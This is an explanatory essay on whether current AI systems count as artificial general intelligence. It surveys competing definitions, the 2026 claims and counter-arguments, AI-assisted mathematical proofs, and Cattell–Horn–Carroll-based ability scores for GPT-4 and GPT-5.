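# Is the Gap Between AI and AGI Closing? Evidence on Generality, Physical Understanding and Infrastructure

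## What is meant by the gap between AI and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. For decades every working system was narrow, and AGI was something researchers hoped for or warned about. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit neatly into either category, and in September 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether they had become AGI.

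On 3 September, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with a welcome to "the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, but adds that none of this made the claim false.

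Neither man named a test for AGI. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found no particular definition or threshold in either statement (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The Next Web read Brockman as relying on OpenAI's phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify what to measure.

Huang had made the same claim in March, but then it was based on a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a metric that Fortune (2026) called "very unusual". Huang thought it already could, but his example was modest. R&D World described it as an app that goes viral, reaches $1 billion and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His September claim included no such test, as Roytburg (2026) noted in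 *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quickly replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which quotes Marcus, accepted that AGI was here and accused the sceptics of changing the criteria. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

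### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions and work through problems. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, so this one training task can yield a system with many uses. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions, using tools such as a web browser, to reach a goal. Engineers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software called a harness, which gives the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

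Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. It is not always obvious whether a score describes the model or the whole system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The paper concedes that, oddly, the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness (the software and tools around it), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. On one benchmark, changing the harness but not the model raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

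### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technologies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in essentially any phase of an industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the term, and in 2001 Shane Legg independently coined it as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. In a passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, the book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones that were unknown to them when they were built.

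The early idea of AGI therefore included learning but did not require surpassing people. Goertzel and his circle had come through the 1990s, a lean period for the field, when talk of building thinking machines could make a researcher look like "a nutcase". They used the term to promote an ambition that most of their colleagues had dropped. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Many people now use AGI to mean something well above that point, which the pioneers would have called superintelligence, and this change in meaning caused some of the disagreement in September.

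### Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to clarify the terms came from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. The grid separates two things that the word "general" tends to blur: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

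Performance has six levels. Level 0 is no AI. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require it to reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and at Level 5 it outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality has two values, narrow and general, and the general category includes metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

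*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at Level 4 in the narrow column. A modern chess engine that no human can beat meets the bar for Level 5, but it is still narrow, and getting better at chess will not move it into the general column.

Morris and colleagues placed the language models of September 2023 at Level 1 in the general column of their grid, because the chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2 but did most other things worse. To reach "Competent AGI", the level that the paper matches with most older conceptions of AGI, a system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks. A current model such as Astra is in the same column but performs at a much higher level, far above Level 2 in mathematics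 and programming. It is harder to say whether it meets the Competent standard on most tasks. Morris and colleagues warned that unambiguous ratings would need a standard set of tasks, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The general column specifically requires two of these, learning and metacognition.

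The grid has only two columns, so it can show whether a system has crossed the gap but not whether it has become more general without crossing. For this reason, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two values with five grades of generality.

### Four definitions

Levels of AGI is a scale, and it can hold several definitions at once. Four of them recur in the dispute.

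*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures AI systems against a well-educated adult and scores them from 0% to 100%. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it performs. He argues, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that developers can make a system skilled with enough training data without necessarily giving it any general reasoning ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

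The remaining definition is the most abstract. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones. The formula does not compare the agent with humans or set a threshold for "AGI", so anyone who wants to apply that label on this basis has to choose a threshold. No one can calculate the exact value, because no general procedure exists for finding K.

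| Definition | What counts as success | Where disputes arise |
|---|---|---|
| Educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Matching the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities | Which abilities to test and how to weight them |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Acquiring any new skill with as little experience as a person needs | What is really new to a system trained on much of the internet |
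| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | Which work has value, and whether the system must actually be doing it |
| Universal (Legg and Hutter) | Achieving goals across many environments | Which environments to sample, and where to set a threshold |

A system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and still fail Chollet's. Suppose a company trains a system on millions of recorded working days from most of the occupations in the economy, and the system then does those jobs better than the staff, without supervision. It would satisfy the charter even if it needed fifty thousand hands to learn a newly invented card game that a person could pick up in an evening. By Chollet's standard, it would be a poor learner despite the many skills it had gained from extensive training.

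Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only when task performance was the sole standard. It failed on Levels of AGI, on the ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, and on efficient learning. It could not be judged on the economic definition because data were lacking on whether AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence predates Astra, so the individual verdicts may not hold. The finding that the verdicts differ by definition is more reliable. Aguilera Briones concludes that the definitions describe different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

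### The alleged shortfalls

People who deny that AGI has arrived mostly point to accuracy, to grounding in the physical world, or to missing infrastructure.

The complaint about accuracy is that models do well on average but still fail too often and too unpredictably to work unsupervised. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model completed the task, which a benchmark would probably count as a success, but Halperin told Roytburg, "I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours."

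Grounding is the connection between a system's internal representations and the things in the world they stand for. Critics argue that without it, a model that has learned about cups mostly from text may have a poor understanding of what happens when one slides off a table. A separate criticism is that AI cannot yet do much manual work. One of the tests Marcus has proposed for AGI is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

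Infrastructure means everything outside a model that it needs to do a job, such as computing power and electricity, access to a firm's software and records, and rules about who answers for mistakes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that for two years a model could use a program only if someone had written a special connector for it, and much software offered no way to write one. Astra partly removes that obstacle by operating the screen, keyboard and mouse directly. Companies still have to work out guardrails and oversight.

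Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recorded broad expert agreement that general-purpose AI could not very reliably produce text free of false statements, do useful robotic work such as housework, or solve mathematical problems that call for novel insight. By September, two reported results had cast doubt on the mathematics entry. Fried reported that Astra had helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and that OpenAI had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI credited the proposed Navier–Stokes proof to a stronger internal model, and the AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

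Which shortfalls count against AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues treat accuracy as part of performance, so a model that writes code but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough depth. They do not require physical tasks, though they allow that a body might be necessary for some kinds of knowledge. They also do not require deployment, because law, ethics and custom can keep a capable system out of a workplace. A world with no household robots and hardly any AI in its offices could therefore contain AGI by their account. That is much harder to maintain under OpenAI's charter, since much valuable work is physical and the natural evidence that a system outperforms people at work is the work it has done.

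### Size, direction and number

People arguing about "the gap" conflate three questions: how large it is, whether it is shrinking, and whether there is one gap or several. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Measuring the size of the gap requires a definition of AGI and a unit. Brockman gave neither when he said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", as R&D World reported. It is easier to tell whether the gap is closing, because that only requires making the same measurement on two dates. A billion-dollar app that soon fails is an easier target than Gubrud's definition, a system that can stand in for a human mind in any industrial operation. A speaker who switches from Gubrud's definition to the easier target can make the gap appear to close without any change in the machines. Sceptics can make it appear to widen by switching to a harder target, as Forrester accused them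 of doing. The size of the gap also doesn't show how fast it is closing. A system that improves from 60% to 95% accuracy has covered most of the distance to perfect accuracy, but it is still useless for a job that tolerates only one error in ten thousand.

The least familiar question is whether there is one gap or several. Psychologists speak of general intelligence in people because scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which suggests a common factor behind them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that AI researchers have argued about generality largely without reference to that work. If the abilities of AI systems do not correlate as human abilities do, there may be no single gap to measure. A system would be far ahead of people on some abilities and behind them on others that people find easy, and the gap could close for some abilities while staying open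 for others. Brockman now holds a similar view. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, as he told reporters at the launch, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces.

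## The argument that current systems are already general, and the replies

Seven months before Brockman and Huang made their announcements, four academics at the University of California San Diego had reached much the same conclusion and, unlike the two executives, had argued for it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in the journal *Nature*, answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and their case comes to this:

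1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as ordinary people fix what counts as sufficient. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within them.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a mind that works like ours, or superintelligence.
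3. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of what they say, do and solve. We don't look inside their heads.
4. The same kind of evidence should support the same conclusion about a machine.
5. Current language models supply that evidence, and more of it than we demand of individual people.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, gives their reasons for the list of things that general intelligence does not require. No individual knows everything, and experts make mistakes in their own subjects. The human brain is only one way to build a mind. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but nobody thinks less of human intelligence because of it.

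Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier, named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine might pass for a person in typed conversation, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other San Diego researchers found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues credited the best models of February with the first two tiers but not the third. Their argument does not depend on the superhuman tier, which few people reach.

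### World models, bodies and goals

Critics often object that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how their surroundings behave. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. On this account, a system that can tell you what happens to the tea when you tilt the cup has a world model of cups, at least to that extent. Experiments can test how well current models make such predictions, but the answer assumes that making them is enough, which some critics deny. In the Chinese room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese writes good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. He could answer every question about the cup without knowing that the questions were about tea. Ali Hasan pointed out this conflict with Searle in the discussion below *Is Artificial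 General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' website Daily Nous, and noted that Chen and colleagues do not address it in their Comment.

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They accuse the critics of anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, in the same discussion, found this puzzling because the definition they started from is itself anthropocentric. If the standard is nearly everything cognitive that humans do, a critic who mentions the skilled use of one's hands is applying that standard. Will Conner added that people who think bodies matter usually care about feedback, in which one constantly adjusts one's actions to how the surroundings respond, and which Hawking had all his life.

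Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form their own goals, and that even agents typically act only after a user starts a task. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. The example shows that something without initiative can be called intelligent, but not that it would be *generally* intelligent. Deciding what is worth doing is also a cognitive task, and employers pay managers and scientists to do it.

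Chen and colleagues' answer about learning is their least convincing. Children learn concepts from few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but how long each took to learn it is relevant to how well they would cope with a game they have never seen, such as Go. On Chollet's definition, that learning time is the main thing to ask about.

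### Performance and flexibility

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, mainly disputes the claim that models have supplied evidence of generality. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow competence and removes the real-world context, so a high score is weak evidence of how a system copes with novelty or shifting objectives. Developers also train on the benchmarks, or on synthetic data that closely resemble them. Passing the Turing test can easily mislead too, since Eugene Goostman, an early chatbot, reportedly did so by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of its judges. In medicine, they cite work in which models stayed accurate even with key inputs missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the data. The models were probably not relying on the missing inputs. They also cite low estimates of AI's effect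 on productivity.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues further argue that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI, from robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments to good scores on a set of tests. This is partly right, because the early idea of AGI included learning to solve unfamiliar problems, and the chess-master reply drops that requirement. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which does not mention how an agent obtains its rewards. That definition supports a demand for broader tests, but not their other main objection, which is about what goes on inside the system.

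That objection starts from the lesson in cognitive psychology that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The birds succeeded even on pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that language models present the same problem on a larger scale. Their main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Loru, Quattrociocchi and others, in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions.

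The models' final classifications often matched people's, but the criteria behind them differed systematically. When a source was controversial and the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgment, citing uncertainty, missing corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to classify the same source confidently, even when the input included an explicit statement that the evidence was uncertain. The researchers call this *epistemia*, substituting what sounds plausible for an evaluation of the evidence.

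Staying confident despite flagged uncertainty is a real shortcoming, and it matters for any job in which "I can't tell" is sometimes the right answer. It is less clear that this supports the claim about hidden processes, because confidence is a behaviour, and the researchers found the problem by comparing the behaviour of models with that of people. A test would catch it by scoring confidence as well as verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that people had been looking at too little behaviour, but it does not show that they should look at something other than behaviour.

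### Whether the same evidence supports the same conclusion

Other critics accept that models behave impressively but deny that we can infer intelligence from a machine's behaviour as we do from a person's. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, calls the symmetry between the two "fictitious". We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no explanation for it other than intelligence. But engineers built language models, and we know that they operate by statistically optimising the prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence.

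Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who joined the Daily Nous discussion, made a related point. A glance at an apple in a grocery store is enough to tell you that it grew on a tree. If you learn that many people have been making things that look like fruit, a glance is no longer enough, even though your eyesight hasn't changed. Inference to the best explanation, which we use to infer someone's intelligence from their behaviour, has to use all the available information, including how a thing came about.

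A little probability shows why Maudlin is right about this. How far a passed examination favours understanding over memorisation depends on the ratio

P(pass | understanding) / P(pass | memorisation)

If someone who had memorised the answers would pass as easily as someone who understood the material, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change our view of whether the candidate understood it. Memorisation is usually an unlikely explanation for a human candidate, because hardly anyone can memorise ten thousand past papers, but it was a serious possibility from the start for a model trained on much of the internet. The premise that the same evidence should support the same conclusion is therefore false as it stands, because it holds only against the same background knowledge. Questions that memorisation could not answer would raise the ratio well above 1 for people and machines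 alike.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to functionalism, the theory of mind behind the argument. As he describes it, functionalism holds that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He thinks the AI industry has turned this idea into a "design brief". Engineers optimise a model to produce language that resembles that of thinking people, and others then treat the resemblance as evidence of thought. He argues that using the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it is circular. In his view, we should say only that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law.

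The circularity is a serious problem for the Turing-test tier, where judges assess only whether the machine seems human. It is a much smaller problem where answers can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio grants this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

### Failures that no person would make

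A model that wins a gold medal in mathematics may still make an elementary mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that such a mistake doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, and we still call them generally intelligent. This reply works against a single odd error, because the error shows only that the model is unlike us, and they never claimed that it was like us.

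It works less well against the objection about how errors are distributed. When a young lawyer passes the bar exam, her new firm assumes, without testing her, that she will notice if page six of a contract is missing. The exam tests only a small sample of what she can do, but the assumption is safe because long experience has shown that people who can pass it can also do things like this. Nobody has comparable experience of language models, and their childish mistakes are a sign that their abilities are not linked in the same way. A model's exam result is therefore evidence of how well it does on the exam and perhaps on similar tasks. To conclude that it can do "almost all cognitive tasks", we would have to test it on the others too.

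Behaviour can therefore still be evidence of generality, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Chen and colleagues drew. Errors count against generality when they show that an ability is missing or unreliable across many domains. The overconfidence about news sources could be such an error if it also appears in medicine and accounting. The blog post *Turing cycles* goes further and describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another.

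### What an objection about mechanism predicts

Vannacci's objection does not identify anything that current systems will fail to do, as an objection to a claim about their abilities should. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known generative mechanism cannot fully explain. No amount of success on any task would clearly meet that condition, because a language model does everything by predicting tokens. We would also not hold people to the same condition. If neuroscientists could one day explain everything anyone says by how neurons produce speech, we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent.

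Engineers know a model's training objective and the arithmetic it performs, but as the essay *Against LLM Reductionism* points out, that doesn't tell us how the trained model functions or which abilities can arise from training on next-token prediction. Bergen, one of the four authors in *Nature*, told Johnson that the builders of these systems "do not understand why we were successful".

Edward Feser, a philosopher, is more explicit in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, where he compares AI to stage magic. Because we know what kind of methods Penn and Teller use, we know they only simulate magic, and a better trick would not change our minds. Likewise, he says, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so improving a program yields "a more convincing simulation". He may be right about meaning, but his view is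 compatible with every possible level of performance, so it doesn't help employers, regulators or anyone else predict what AI will be able to do next year.

Maudlin's main example has the same limitation. He imagines a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to anything one could type. The table would pass every test without being at all intelligent, so intelligence cannot simply be a matter of behaviour. That seems correct as a conceptual point, but it leaves open whether any machine we could build would behave that well in this way.

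Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" hold that the models merely recombine patterns from their training data. As Johnson puts their view, they predict that models working this way must fail on truly new problems. In early 2026, after models had solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Quattrociocchi and two colleagues applied a version of this objection to mathematics. Citing Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, they argued that these results mostly came from rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open only because they were obscure.

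### The proofs of 2026

That was a fair description when they wrote it. Alberto reports in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem". In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 families of results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried a single model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that the solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computing.

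One of them was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a large class of optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large cases unless P equals NP. Proofs in this area usually encode each possible answer with a lot of redundancy, so that the whole can be checked by reading a few symbols, and specialists have a small stock of codes for doing this. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper that night. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was built recursively and differed from both the "long code" and the "short code" she knew. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations,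 and complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

Her last complaint bears on the charge that AI only recombines known ideas. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a given technique cannot settle a given problem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, brings up such barrier results after joking that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. A correct proof that gets past a barrier must contain something that the barred technique lacked. Moshkovitz is one expert giving a first impression formed in an evening, but the proof has been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A new code is also the kind of result that would be unexpected if AI only recombined known ideas.

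OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture in October, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Its proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only the year before. The result is evidence of depth because of how much follows from it, regardless of how novel its ideas are.

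Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a beginner's version of the hypothesis, in which the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what you would get if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, with an error of roughly √*n* at most. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades as the problem to watch, so this result makes it harder to suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A sceptic could suspect that of OpenAI's results, because the company had picked which of its successes to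 publish.

One question is whether the proof recombined existing ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cites Tao's remark in March that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Alpöge's account, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, sounds more like a new connection. An older argument by Stepanov settles an analogous problem using multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, but multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting. Claude then proposed mimicking multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X*,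 the chain has √*X* links.

Outside experts are more cautious. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The new proof, he said, seemed to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was new theory and how much was existing technique.

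The proof weakens the critics' argument whether or not it contains new theory. If it does, the models can do more than recombine known ideas. If it uses only existing techniques, then recombination was enough to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, and is no longer a limitation worth worrying about. We can't conclude in either case whether Claude understands anything, but the testable part of the objection was the prediction that models would fail on hard new problems, and in mathematics that prediction was wrong.

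De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would say that there is no proof yet, because a proof has to give people insight. On their definition, the same argument could become a proof later, once enough mathematicians have understood it, without any change in what the machine did.

### Depth in one subject

Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature* with two others, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had much to do with AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. That is true of this proof, but most of the October results came from a single prompt. He also compares the achievement to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive use of brute force that generalised to little else. The comparison is imperfect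 because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude belongs to a family of models that people also use to write software and draft letters.

His stronger point is about checking a model's work. A model can use Lean to check whether each step of a proof is valid, and Lean's library, mathlib, contains over two million lines of formalised mathematics that people built up over years. Nothing like this exists for medicine, business or robotics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus had complained that OpenAI disclosed so little about its procedure that the October results might be a step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever". The record of errors gives his worry some support. By Aaronson's count in November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had been retracted. More mistakes by the same kind of system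 reach publication when no machine checks its work, and most human work has no such check.

Besides proving statements, mathematicians build concepts that explain why they are true, and Hindustan Times reports that it is unclear whether AI can do this. In addition, a person decided that the question behind each of these results was worth asking. The results therefore fit the picture of an oracle that answers when consulted, but they are not evidence of general intelligence for someone who thinks it includes setting one's own goals.

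Results outside mathematics are weaker. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying and failing to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed at this, so it is weak evidence of a limit. But physics ultimately depends on experiments, which a proof checker cannot run. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

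In February, Chen and colleagues did not claim that any model had reached the superhuman tier. By December, there was a strong case that models had reached it in mathematics. On the grid from Levels of AGI, though, this is a gain in performance, not generality. Chen and colleagues' argument depends most on its premise about breadth, and supporting that premise requires testing the same systems on memory, perception, planning and the other human cognitive abilities.

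## Scores across the range of human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities to test in people, and two groups of AI researchers have adapted that work to measure how broad AI systems' abilities are. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses it to score two models. A team at Google DeepMind has published a different procedure but no scores yet for any real system.

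### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but some tests are more closely correlated than others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a fair amount of history, but may be only average at picturing how a shape would look from behind. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to infer a set of abilities, smaller than the number of tests, that could explain them. Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines the classifications of human abilities that the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll developed with this method.

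The theory has three levels. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples, are at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this structure.

A standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six of them as physical or sensory. They kept vision and hearing but left out touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

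### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues group the remaining abilities under ten headings, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. Each heading covers several smaller tests worth a few points at most.

Knowledge of science, for example, is worth two points. A model passes chemistry or biology by scoring a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam that American high-school students take for college credit. In physics it needs a 5 on two exams. Passing one of the three subjects earns one point, and passing two or more earns both. The examiners also have to check that the model has not memorised the answers.

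Another test, worth one point, measures what the paper calls adaptation, and GPT-5 got no credit for it. The paper's example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number without being told the rule. The tester says only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and in the usual clinical version changes the rule without warning.

The full results, in points out of ten, are these:

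| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
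| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
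| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, with one more point for working memory.

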